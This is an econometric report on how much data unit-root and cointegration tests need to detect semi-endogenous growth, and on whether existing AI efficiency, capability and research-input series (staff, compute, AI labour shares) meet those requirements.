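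The projected speed of the decline is much less reliable. Kruse-Andersen takes a λ of 0.042 from Venturini's industry study, which implies φ ≈ 0.90 given his value of c. In his simulation, 1−φ, or about 10 percent, of any gap therefore closes each year. This calculation omits the factor g, as Herzer's conversion does. Including g would reduce the figure to roughly 0.1 percent. The value of φ is just as uncertain, since the published version, with data to 2018, points to a negative φ.

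So far, growth has been faster than the gloomier projection. The Bureau puts TFP growth in private business at 1.1 percent a year for 2019–2025, although hours worked grew by only 0.4 percent. Rising research intensity may explain part of the difference. Kruse-Andersen assumed that research spending would stay at 2.75 percent of GDP, or reach 3.25 percent in an optimistic scenario, and actual spending has already passed both. On his estimates, an increase from 2.75 to 3.4 percent eventually raises TFP by about 6 percent. If most of that gain came within ten years, it would temporarily add around half a percentage point to annual growth.

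## How long a data series the tests need

Fifty years of annual data are too few to detect the slow adjustment that semi-endogenous theory predicts for the United States. Even the best unit-root test would need about 165 years for a 50% chance of detecting it, and a standard cointegration test could need several centuries. But these figures depend on how fast productivity grows. For a technology that improves sixfold each year, the unit-root test could need only about eight years and the cointegration test fewer than thirty.

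### The power of unit-root tests

The power of the Dickey-Fuller test depends on ρ, the share of a gap that remains after one period. In simulations with 100 observations reported in Walter Enders's textbook *Applied Econometric Time Series*, the test rejected a unit root at the 5 percent level in 87 percent of samples when ρ was 0.8, 33 percent when it was 0.9 and 13 percent when it was 0.95. Power depends mainly on the number of observations multiplied by 1−ρ, so these results also give the approximate power for shorter series.

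| ρ | 25 observations | 50 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 8% | 13% |

The test also rejects a true unit root 5 percent of the time, so a power of 6 or 8 percent is close to useless. Extra terms in the regression reduce power further. *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length* (Arltová and Fedorová, 2016) ran the augmented test on 3,000 simulated series for each value of ρ. With 25 observations, the test usually missed stationarity whenever ρ was above 0.3, even in series where more than half of any gap closed within one period.

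Newer tests need less data. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1992), in *Efficient Tests For An Autoregressive Unit Root*, calculated that the ordinary test needs 1.9 times as much data as their DF-GLS test to reach a power of 50 percent. In short samples, part of this advantage comes from rejecting true unit roots too often. Arltová and Fedorová found that DF-GLS did so in 10 percent of samples with 25 observations and 9 percent with 50, about twice as often as it should.

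No test can completely separate unit-root series from stationary ones because, as Cochrane points out, every unit-root process has stationary processes arbitrarily close to it. With a limited sample, an economist can at best rule out adjustment faster than some speed. Economists testing growth models can therefore more usefully ask whether a test would have detected adjustment at the speed the theory predicts.

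### Why years matter more than observations

Sampling the same period more often adds many observations but little more power. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis* (1985), Pierre Perron and Robert Shiller held the span of the data fixed, varied how often they sampled it, and found that power depended more on the span than on the number of observations.

*Why Frequency Matters for Unit Root Testing* (Boswijk and Klaassen, 2004) explains the result with an example in which a fifth of any gap closes each year.

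| Data | Observations | Share of the gap that closes between observations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years, annual | 25 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 25 years, quarterly | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 100 years, annual | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |

Quarterly sampling provides four times as many observations, but the series moves only a quarter as far back towards its average between them. The product of these two quantities stays at 5, which gives the test a power of about 13 percent. A century of annual data raises the product to 20 and the power to 87 percent. A test can show that a series returns to its average only if the series does so several times during the sample, and measuring more often does not increase the number of returns.

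Five years of monthly data cannot replace fifty years of annual data, although they contain more observations. If a fifth of the gap closes each year, only about 1.8 percent closes each month. The number of observations times the share of the gap that closes per period is 60 × 0.018, or 1.1, for the monthly data and 50 × 0.2, or 10, for the annual data. The Dickey-Fuller test would have a power of about 6 percent with the monthly data and 33 percent with the annual data.

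In 1991, Campbell and Perron recommended testing annual data over as long a period as possible. They also warned that seasonal adjustment, which monthly and quarterly series often need, biases the tests towards finding a unit root. But a longer period is more likely to include a structural break, and statisticians often filled gaps in early data by drawing straight lines between known values.

Sampling frequency matters when the gap closes quickly relative to the time between observations. In the master's thesis *Revisiting cointegration tests*, Papapanagiotou (2019) simulated the Engle-Granger test on pairs of cointegrated series. Half of any gap remains after 2.9 years in the first three rows of the table, compared with about eight months in the last row.

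| Half-life of the gap | Span | Power, monthly data | Power, quarterly data | Power, annual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 33 years | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 2.9 years | 66 years | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| 2.9 years | 99 years | 53% | 42% | 27% |
| 8 months | 33 years | 64% | 43% | 13% |

When adjustment is slow, 66 annual observations give more power than 396 monthly observations, which cover only 33 years. When adjustment is fast, annual data miss most of the movement, because nearly two thirds of each gap closes before the next observation. According to Papapanagiotou's review of earlier simulations, Zhou (2001) also found that more frequent data could add considerable power over spans of 30 to 50 years if adjustment was not too slow.

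In the slow case, ρ is about 0.79 in annual data, close to the value in the first row of the Dickey-Fuller table. Yet the cointegration test has a power of only 27 percent with 99 annual observations, compared with 87 percent for the unit-root test with 100. Part of the difference arises because the cointegration test has to estimate the coefficient between the two series, but the simulations may also differ in their lags and trend terms.

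Boswijk and Klaassen found another exception for data with occasional extreme movements and long spells of high volatility. Tests that model these features gain power from daily data. One such test rejected a unit root in the price-adjusted yen-dollar exchange rate, while the Dickey-Fuller test did not. This exception is of little use for research input, which statistical agencies mostly measure once a year.

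### False findings in the Johansen test

In short samples, the Johansen test often finds cointegration between unrelated series because its usual thresholds come from theory that holds only for very long series. Johansen (2002), in *A Small Sample Correction for the Test of Cointegrating Rank*, measured how often this happens by generating five unrelated random walks 10,000 times and testing them at the 5 percent level. The last column shows the rate of false findings after his correction.

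| Lags | 50 observations | 100 observations | 500 observations | 50 observations, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 16.9% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 27.8% | 9.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 43.8% | 10.3% | 31.7% |

With five series and four lags, each equation has at least 20 coefficients to estimate from 50 observations. The equations then fit chance patterns in the data, and these produce false evidence of a long-run relation.

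The simplest correction, by Sung Ahn and Gregory Reinsel, multiplies the test statistic by (T − nk)/T, where T is the number of observations, n the number of series and k the number of lags. *Finite-Sample Sizes of Johansen's Likelihood Ratio Tests for Cointegration* (Cheung and Lai, 1993) instead uses simulations to approximate the correct thresholds for different sample lengths, numbers of series and lags. Ericsson and MacKinnon provide thresholds of this kind for cointegration tests based on an error-correction model.

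These corrections affect some of Ha and Howitt's results. Ha and Howitt ran nine tests for cointegration among research input, productivity and the size of the economy, and six exceeded the threshold of 29.68, which indicates cointegration. With 50 observations and two lags, the Ahn-Reinsel correction in effect raises the threshold to 33.7, and all six still pass. With four lags, the threshold rises to 39.1, and the three tests that use data on researchers in the five economies fail. Ha and Howitt's finding that productivity and research input alone are not cointegrated would not change, because the correction makes cointegration harder to find.

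Johansen's own correction also allows for short-run patterns in the data. He found that it works reasonably well as long as the number of series times the number of lags is less than a fifth of the number of observations. Two series with two lags therefore need at least 20 observations, and three series with four lags need 60. These are minimums for avoiding false findings, and the tests may still have very little power in a sample that meets them.

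Correcting the test also reduces its power. Johansen simulated data resembling 53 quarterly observations of Danish money, income and two interest rates. Without a correction, the test found cointegration in 19 percent of samples where none existed. The correction reduced this to 6 percent but also lowered the chance of detecting a true relation from 91 to 77 percent.

False findings are most common when changes in the series are persistent, so that the series are nearly I(2). With 50 observations, two lags and 60 percent of each change carrying over to the next period, Johansen's uncorrected test found cointegration between unrelated series in 83 percent of samples. With 90 percent carrying over, it did so in 98 percent. These simulations again used five series, and the distortion should be smaller with two or three. But the growth of research input tends to change slowly, and filling gaps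 in the data by assuming constant growth is likely to make the problem worse.

Toda (1995), in *Finite Sample Performance of Likelihood Ratio Tests for Cointegrating Ranks*, found that the test's performance is very sensitive to the speed of adjustment. It also depends on how strongly the shocks that open gaps are correlated with the shocks that move the series permanently. He concluded that 100 observations are not enough.

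### The cost of lags and trends

Dickey-Fuller regressions also become unreliable when they include too many terms. A common rule, which Arltová and Fedorová take from William Schwert, sets the maximum number of lags at 12 × (T/100)^(1/4), where T is the number of observations. For 25 observations, the maximum is eight lags. After taking changes and lags, the regression has 16 usable observations to estimate ten coefficients. Using fewer lags leaves more usable observations but risks the false rejections that Herzer found in tests of research intensity.

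Including an unnecessary trend reduces the test's power, but leaving out a necessary one is worse. Campbell and Perron show that power then falls towards zero as the sample grows. Even when a trend is necessary, including it means the test needs more data. With only an intercept, the best possible test reaches 50 percent power when the number of observations times 1−ρ is about 7. With a trend, that product has to be about 13.5, which takes nearly twice as many years for the same ρ.

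### What panels add

Pooling countries adds information without requiring more years. Economists testing whether exchange rates return to a level set by relative prices faced the same lack of statistical power, so they collected data covering a century or more and pooled many currencies.

How much a panel adds depends on how independent its members are. Suppose the gaps between productivity and research in 19 countries have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, because the same recessions and oil prices affect them all. An average across the 19 is only about as precise as an average across two independent countries. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about as precise as an average across four. The calculation for a panel test is more complicated, but shared shocks limit the test in the same way.

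Subtracting the average across countries each year, as Herzer did, reduces this problem but leaves evidence only about differences between countries. Many panel methods also assume that all countries share the same long-run coefficient. If r is 0.1 in one country and 0.4 in another, fitting a common slope leaves an error that drifts over time in both, and the test may miss both long-run relations.

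### Counting half-lives

Counting the half-lives a sample covers is a simpler way to judge whether it is long enough. If a gap closes at a rate of s per year, its half-life is 0.693/s years, so a sample of T years covers T × s/0.693 half-lives. T × s also determines the power of the tests, so we can convert the results above into the number of half-lives needed for a power of about 50 percent.

| Test | Half-lives needed |
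|---|---|
| Best possible unit-root test, with an intercept | 10 |
| Dickey-Fuller test, with an intercept | 19 |
| Best possible unit-root test, with an intercept and a trend | 19 |
| Engle-Granger test, in Papapanagiotou's simulations with monthly data | About 35 |

The unit-root figures apply when a theory fixes the coefficient between two series in advance. Semi-endogenous theory does not fix r, so the last row is more relevant, but it comes from one simulation design and is only a rough guide.

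For growth models, the rule becomes simpler still. The gap closes at a rate of g(1−φ), where g is productivity growth, so the number of half-lives in a sample is (1−φ) × g × T/0.693. Since g × T/0.693 is the number of times productivity has doubled,

half-lives covered = (1−φ) × doublings of productivity

Going further back in history may therefore add little. If productivity grew tenfold over four centuries, it doubled only 3.3 times, so with 1−φ = 3 those centuries would cover ten half-lives.

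A second form of the rule uses research input. If productivity has kept close to its long-run relation with research, each doubling of research input raises the number of productivity doublings by r, or λ/(1−φ). Therefore

half-lives covered = λ × doublings of research input

λ cannot exceed one in the standard model, so a sample cannot cover more half-lives than the number of times research input doubled. For ten half-lives, research input has to grow about a thousandfold. For nineteen, it has to grow about 500,000-fold. This limit holds whatever the value of φ.

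### The United States and a faster technology

With American productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year and 1−φ = 3, a gap has a half-life of 16.5 years, so fifty years cover three half-lives. Both forms of the rule give this answer, since over that period productivity doubled once and the number of researchers doubled three times.

Even if an economist knew r in advance, the Dickey-Fuller test would have a power of only about 7 percent in this sample. A significant result would be 1.4 times as likely if the relation existed (7 percent) as if it did not (5 percent), and an insignificant result would be almost equally likely either way (93 and 95 percent). On these assumptions, neither result should change anyone's view of semi-endogenous theory by much.

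If a technology improves sixfold a year, its logarithm rises by 1.79 a year. With 1−φ = 0.5, the gap closes at a rate of 0.90 a year and has a half-life of about nine months.

| | US productivity | Technology improving sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of the gap | 16.5 years | 9 months |
| Half-lives covered in 5 years | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Years needed for 10 half-lives | 165 | 8 |
| Years needed for 19 half-lives | 315 | 15 |
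| Years needed for 35 half-lives | 580 | 27 |

Less than two and a half years of data on this technology covers as many half-lives as fifty years of American data. A short calendar span is therefore not enough reason to rule out such a series, but with five years of data the Dickey-Fuller test would still have a power of only about 12 percent.

The comparison also depends on 1−φ, which is disputed. If 1−φ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the half-life is almost four years, and a five-year series covers little more than one half-life. A test on a short series could detect strongly diminishing returns but would probably miss weak ones.

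Several other conditions are harder to meet over a short period. The data must be frequent enough to show adjustment within months, which five annual observations cannot do. Five years of quarterly data provide 20 observations, just enough for Johansen's rule with two series and two lags. Each observation must also be a separate measurement. Interpolating five years of annual research spending into 60 monthly figures adds no new observations to the original five.

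Steady growth in this example also requires research input to grow very quickly. It has to multiply by about 2.5 each year if λ = 1, and by six, as fast as the technology itself, if λ = 0.5.

Research growth must also change during the sample, because two smooth trends can look cointegrated even if they are unrelated. After it changes, productivity growth takes about one half-life to move halfway to its new rate, so the change must last at least that long to be informative. The half-life is 16 years for the United States and nine months for the faster technology. The change should also have a cause other than productivity, such as a budget decision or a supply shortage. Otherwise, research success may have attracted the extra money.

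Finally, r and the way economists measure both series have to stay the same throughout the sample. Over fifty years, wars and new statistical definitions can change them. In a fast-moving field, a new research method or performance measure may change them within a few years, and splitting the sample at each change leaves too few half-lives in each part.

| Requirement | Rough standard | What happens otherwise |
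|---|---|---|
| Span | At least 10 half-lives if theory fixes the coefficient; perhaps 35 if the test has to estimate it | The test usually misses a true relation |
| Real observations | At least two per half-life, and more than five times the number of series multiplied by the number of lags | Annual data miss fast adjustment; the Johansen test finds false relations |
| Order of integration | Log productivity and log research input both I(1), with growth rates that clearly return to an average | Nearly I(2) series produce false cointegration |
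| Stable parameters | The same r, definitions and measurement methods throughout, or a few breaks at known dates | A true relation looks like a drifting gap |
| Independent variation in input | Lasting changes in research growth, of at least one half-life, that productivity did not cause | The estimate of r is only a ratio of two trends |

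## The AI progress and research-input series that exist

There are several data series on AI progress but very few on AI research input. Independent organisations regularly score new models, but no leading laboratory regularly publishes how much staff, computing power and money it puts into research. Evidence on how far AI automates its own development comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

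The progress series have faults too. Some assume steady growth, which leaves no variation for a test to explain, and others include only record-setting models.

### Algorithmic efficiency of language models

Algorithmic efficiency is the nearest AI counterpart to TFP, and researchers calculate it in the same indirect way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it is normally the part of AI improvement left over after accounting for growth in training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

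*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from hundreds of models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction over the period.

This estimate draws on hundreds of results but gives only an average growth rate. A yearly series can be built from it by starting at 1 and multiplying by 2.83 each year, but the logarithm of that series rises by the same 1.04 every year, in a straight line. The series therefore has no shocks for a unit-root test to analyze, and a cointegration test can show only whether research input also follows a straight line. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had to assume constant progress, although they consider the evidence for it quite weak.

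Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, came closer to a real series by estimating efficiency model by model:

1. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.
2. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of C − D. It is 50 percent when the two are equal and flattens out towards 0 and 100 percent.
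3. They estimated k, the rise in capability from a one-unit rise in the logarithm of training compute. For this they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe.
4. They removed the effect of compute from each model's capability.

The last step amounts to

ln A = C/k − ln F + constant

where F is the model's training compute. On their central estimate, efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

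The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama language models. Two of the families imply efficiency growth of four- to fivefold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Individual values of A are also very noisy, because dividing by k, which averages 0.168, multiplies any error in C by about six. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65 and its earlier o3 scores 2.51. If the two had used equal compute, this small gap would mean GPT-5's training was 2.3 times as efficient.

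Errors in the compute estimates also matter, because doubling the estimate of F halves the estimate of A. Cunningham and his co-authors report that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left variation in this proportion with scale out of its main model because it appeared negligible in the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training small models with older and newer methods.

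Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tried saved a small and roughly constant proportion of compute at every scale. The exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency since 2012 when they extrapolate to the training compute implied for 2023 by the trend among notable models. At small scale, the total gain is below 100-fold.

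Measured growth in efficiency therefore depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. If a developer kept using one modern design to train ever larger models, measured efficiency would grow by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

Measured efficiency can rise just because training budgets rise. This is a serious problem for a test of research returns, because research budgets have been rising at the same time. Measured efficiency and research budgets would then move together even if researchers had discovered nothing new.

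The extrapolated gains are not an independent time series either. Gundlach et al. calculated the gain at each level of compute, then converted compute into dates by assuming that training budgets grew 4.1-fold every year, so the path over time is smooth by construction.

One way to avoid estimating k is to measure progress against a fixed target. Cunningham and his co-authors report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Each improvement was demonstrated in an actual training run, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the results on scale suggest that progress at that size may differ greatly from progress in the largest models.

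### Capability scores, time horizons and training loss

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps an updated and rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone scores, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is probably the best single summary of progress, but it does not measure A, because capability also rises when developers spend more on training. On the original Rosetta Stone scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that came from better algorithms.

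The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding new models and benchmarks also changes the estimated scores of old models. Ho and colleagues warn that scores from different fits are hard to compare, so a test would have to take the whole series from a single fit.

In their data, the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated data sets that contained none.

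The pace may have changed again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

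METR's series measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The series begins with GPT-2 in 2019. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, and that Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes.

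By 2026, METR's time-horizon series was close to the longest horizon its tasks could measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. When models outgrow the tasks, measured growth slows even if actual progress does not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

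Time horizons also add less information than an independent series would. The logarithm of the horizon tracks the Rosetta Stone capability score with an R² of 0.85, and the two series cover many of the same models.

Pretraining loss, a newer candidate, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend going back to GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gave that company's curve the following month. These curves come from the companies' own records and do not depend on a choice of benchmarks. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. It also depends on the text used to measure it,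 so one cannot simply join two companies' curves. Like the ECI, it improves with compute as well as with better algorithms.

### The Stockfish chess engine

The most useful efficiency series for time-series work comes from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues tracked the open-source program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, measuring how much less computing time a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Stockfish's developers update it often, so the series has many real observations. It fluctuates slightly around a rising trend, with a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

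A matching research input is hard to find. One could count the people who work on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and this would lower the estimated returns to research. Neither count includes most of the neural-network research behind the jump in 2020.

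| Output series | Period | Real observations and spacing | Main assumption or fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model efficiency, 2024 estimate | 2012–2023 | Hundreds of models, but one growth rate | Constant growth |
| Efficiency from benchmark scores | 2023 or earlier to 2025 | One per model with known compute, at release dates | One value of k, from twelve models |
| Efficiency by scale | 2012–2023 | A small set of experiments, with no dates of their own | Results from small models hold for large ones |
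| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 or earlier to now | One per model, at release dates | A single number describes capability |
| METR time horizons | 2019 to now | One per model tested, at release dates | Ceiling near 16 hours in early 2026 |
| Pretraining loss | GPT-3.5 to 2026 for OpenAI | One per model, at irregular dates | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Stockfish efficiency | 2013–2024 | Many versions, at short and irregular intervals | Jump in 2020; no agreed input series |

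### Running records and irregular dates

To measure progress at the frontier, researchers usually keep only the models that beat all earlier ones. The resulting series of best scores to date can never fall. If six successive models score 10, 12, 11, 9, 15 and 14, the series is 10, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15.

Temporary errors last longer in a series of record scores than in a series of all models' scores. If a model scores three points too high by luck, the error disappears with the next observation in the full series, but stays in the record series until another model beats the inflated score. This makes the record series look more like one with a unit root.

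A record also rises with the number of attempts. Suppose ten equally capable models have random scoring errors, typically of 0.1 units on the Rosetta Stone scale. The best score will on average be 0.15 above their true capability. With 100 models, it will be 0.25 above. At equal compute, this increase would look like a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. More research money usually produces more models, so the record can rise with research input even without progress.

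Irregular release dates cause a separate problem because the standard tests assume equal intervals between observations. Developers may release two important models in one month and none in the next six. If half of a gap between productivity and research closes in nine months, 93 percent of it remains after one month and 63 percent after six. No single value of ρ, the share of the gap that remains from one observation to the next, can describe both intervals.

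Filling empty months with the latest record creates long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and drawing a line between releases creates artificially constant growth. Continuous-time models of the kind Erdil and his co-authors use for idea production can allow for unequal intervals, but they cannot correct the dates. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, and it has good reason to wait until the model beats its rivals. The release date may therefore reflect competition more than the timing of the research.

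### Counts of papers and staff

The longest input series are counts of scientific papers. Ho and Whitfill took theirs from OpenAlex, a database of publications. For language models, they counted papers classified under both natural language processing and deep learning. These counts are real annual observations, and they partly account for differences in researchers' productivity.

However, ideas from other fields also improve language models. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which owe a great deal to computer vision research. Counting vision papers as well would include a lot of irrelevant research. Paper counts also have the same weakness as patent counts in the national studies, because papers are partly a product of research rather than an input to it.

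Staff numbers are closer to the researcher counts in national data. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. They guess that compute makes up 67 percent of research costs, and weighting the two growth rates accordingly gives growth in combined research input of about 3.2-fold a year. This estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which has probably grown more slowly.

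According to Epoch AI's figures, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. This total includes sales and business staff, so it can grow faster or slower than research staff.

There are few real observations. Interpolating a few yearly headcounts into monthly figures would add no information and would make growth artificially smooth, as it did in the national studies.

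### Research compute and spending

Data on research compute are even scarcer. An estimate cited by Cunningham and his co-authors covers only OpenAI in 2024. It found that about 10 percent of the company's research compute went to the final training of released models and the rest to experiments and other training. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, but many of those chips serve customers rather than research. Anthropic has published how it divides its compute between different kinds of research, but only for one week in July 2026.

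No series of total research spending exists. Epoch AI has used company filings to estimate what several developers spend on research compute, but these are isolated figures.

Even a complete spending series would need a price index, and none exists for AI research. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research spending in a year. It spends 60 percent on compute, which becomes 30 percent cheaper, and 40 percent on staff, whose pay rises by 5 percent. Its real research input has grown about 2.4-fold. A general price index would understate this growth, whereas in national data it tends to overstate the growth of research input.

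| Input series | Period | Real observations and spacing | Main assumption or fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | As far back as the database allows | One a year | Papers measure effort; ideas do not cross fields |
| Laboratory staff | About 2022–2025 | A few per company, at irregular dates | All staff stand in for researchers |
| Research compute | 2022–2025 for OpenAI's total compute spending | Roughly annual; a research breakdown for 2024 only | Research use grows in line with total use |
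| Research spending | Isolated recent estimates | No repeated series | No suitable price index |

### AI labour as a missing research input

All the staff series assume that people do the research, which was a reasonable simplification until 2025 but no longer is. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August. The share had been below 1 percent in February.

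*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the estimate. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

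These ratings indicate how much a headcount could miss, though they don't measure research input. If staff spent no time on the 26 percent of work that Claude leads, the same number of people could do 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work. Almost all of that increase would have come within six months, while the headcount stayed the same. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise the work and the tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones, or higher, because AI also speeds up many of the other tasks.

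Surveys measure the contribution more directly. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools increased the value of their work. The median answer ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on the question. The median reported speedup was threefold, but people may spend some of the time they save on less valuable tasks. Asked one of the value questions about different dates, respondents put the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026.

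If a laboratory doubled its staff in that year and these answers were right, its effective labour would have grown by a factor of 2 × 2/1.3, or about 3.1. Headcount would have understated the log growth by more than a third.

The answers probably exaggerate the gain. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated by an average of 40 percentage points how much AI changed the time they spent on tasks. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for the new survey replied, and METR's own staff, who know the earlier finding well, reported the smallest gains. Respondents also gave the March 2025 figure from memory a year later, so the survey provides one contemporary observation rather than a time series.

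Counting lines of code would give more frequent data but a worse measure of research input. Cunningham and his co-authors cite figures showing that lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Research input per engineer is unlikely to have grown nearly that much.

A better approach is to treat AI labour as a separate input. Cunningham and his co-authors propose calculating the growth of research input as

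growth of X = S₁ × growth of staff + S₂ × growth of experimental compute + S₃ × growth of inference compute

where each S is that input's share of research spending. Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models, in this case the ones that help with research. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 percent or less, but OpenAI's statement gives neither the starting nor the final level.

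The companies themselves have better records. For its study of Anthropic, METR examined data on training compute and staffing and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica reports. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative to avoid helping other developers.

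Even complete spending data would not fully measure AI labour, because a newer model can do more research with the same compute. Correcting for this would require adjusting AI labour for the model's capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency. Research input would then rise automatically whenever A rose, and the two series would be related even if additional research had no effect on progress.

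## Whether the tests can be run on AI data

The AI data do not yet support a cointegration test. The most suitable pair of series, language-model efficiency and research compute, fails four of the five requirements, and there are too few data points to check the fifth. Longer series may not solve the problem, because AI systems are taking over part of the research. Efficiency then affects research input as well as being affected by it, so a regression of one on the other may no longer estimate r.

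Researchers have instead assumed the semi-endogenous model is true and estimated r. Their central estimates for AI and other software range from about 0.8 to 3.5. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1, the value above which fully automated research would accelerate.

### Language-model efficiency and research compute

Benchmark scores give one efficiency estimate per model. Total compute spending at OpenAI or Anthropic can stand in for research compute, although some of that spending goes to serving customers.

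| Requirement | What the data offer | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 half-lives | At most about 6.5 | No |
| Two observations per half-life, and at least 20 for a test with two lags | About one compute figure a year | No |
| Both logarithms I(1) | Too few compute figures to test | Unknown |
| Stable parameters and measurement | A new kind of model in 2024; one conversion from capability to efficiency for all models | No |
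| Changes in research growth that progress did not cause | Fast, fairly steady growth, partly because models improved | No |

The data come closest to meeting the tests' requirement for span. If efficiency stays near its long-run relation with research, a sample cannot cover more half-lives than the number of times research input doubled. OpenAI's compute spending doubled 5.7 times between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of 6.5 doublings. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at its recent rate of fourfold a year, it would reach ten doublings in 2028.

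Ten half-lives are enough only if a theory fixes the coefficient in advance. Semi-endogenous theory does not, so the rough standard is 35 half-lives. Thirty-five doublings from $433 million would raise annual spending to more than 100,000 times world output. Cheaper chips and more capable AI researchers add doublings that don't show up in spending figures, but they would have to supply most of the 35.

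The shortage of observations is easier to fix. Quarterly figures would supply the minimum of 20 in five years.

### Research input that accelerates

AI research budgets may not have a stable growth rate. Suppose a laboratory's research input X triples every year until a funding round permanently raises its growth, so that it quadruples every year. ln X is 1.4 above its old path after five years and 2.9 above it after ten. If shocks to the growth rate never fade, the growth rate has a unit root and ln X is I(2).

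A single I(2) series cannot be cointegrated with an I(1) series. Log efficiency, ln A, has no I(2) component to offset the one in ln X, so ln A − r × ln X is I(2) for every r except zero. In a very long sample, this mismatch would count against semi-endogenous theory. The theory predicts that a permanent change in the growth of X eventually changes the growth of A by r times as much, so ln A should also be I(2). In a short sample, the growth of A may not have had time to respond.

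If both series are I(2), the ordinary test still looks for the wrong combination. In the production function, ln A − r × ln X also depends on the logarithm of A's growth rate, which now wanders. The stationary combination therefore has a third term:

ln A − r × ln X + ln(growth of A) / (1−φ)

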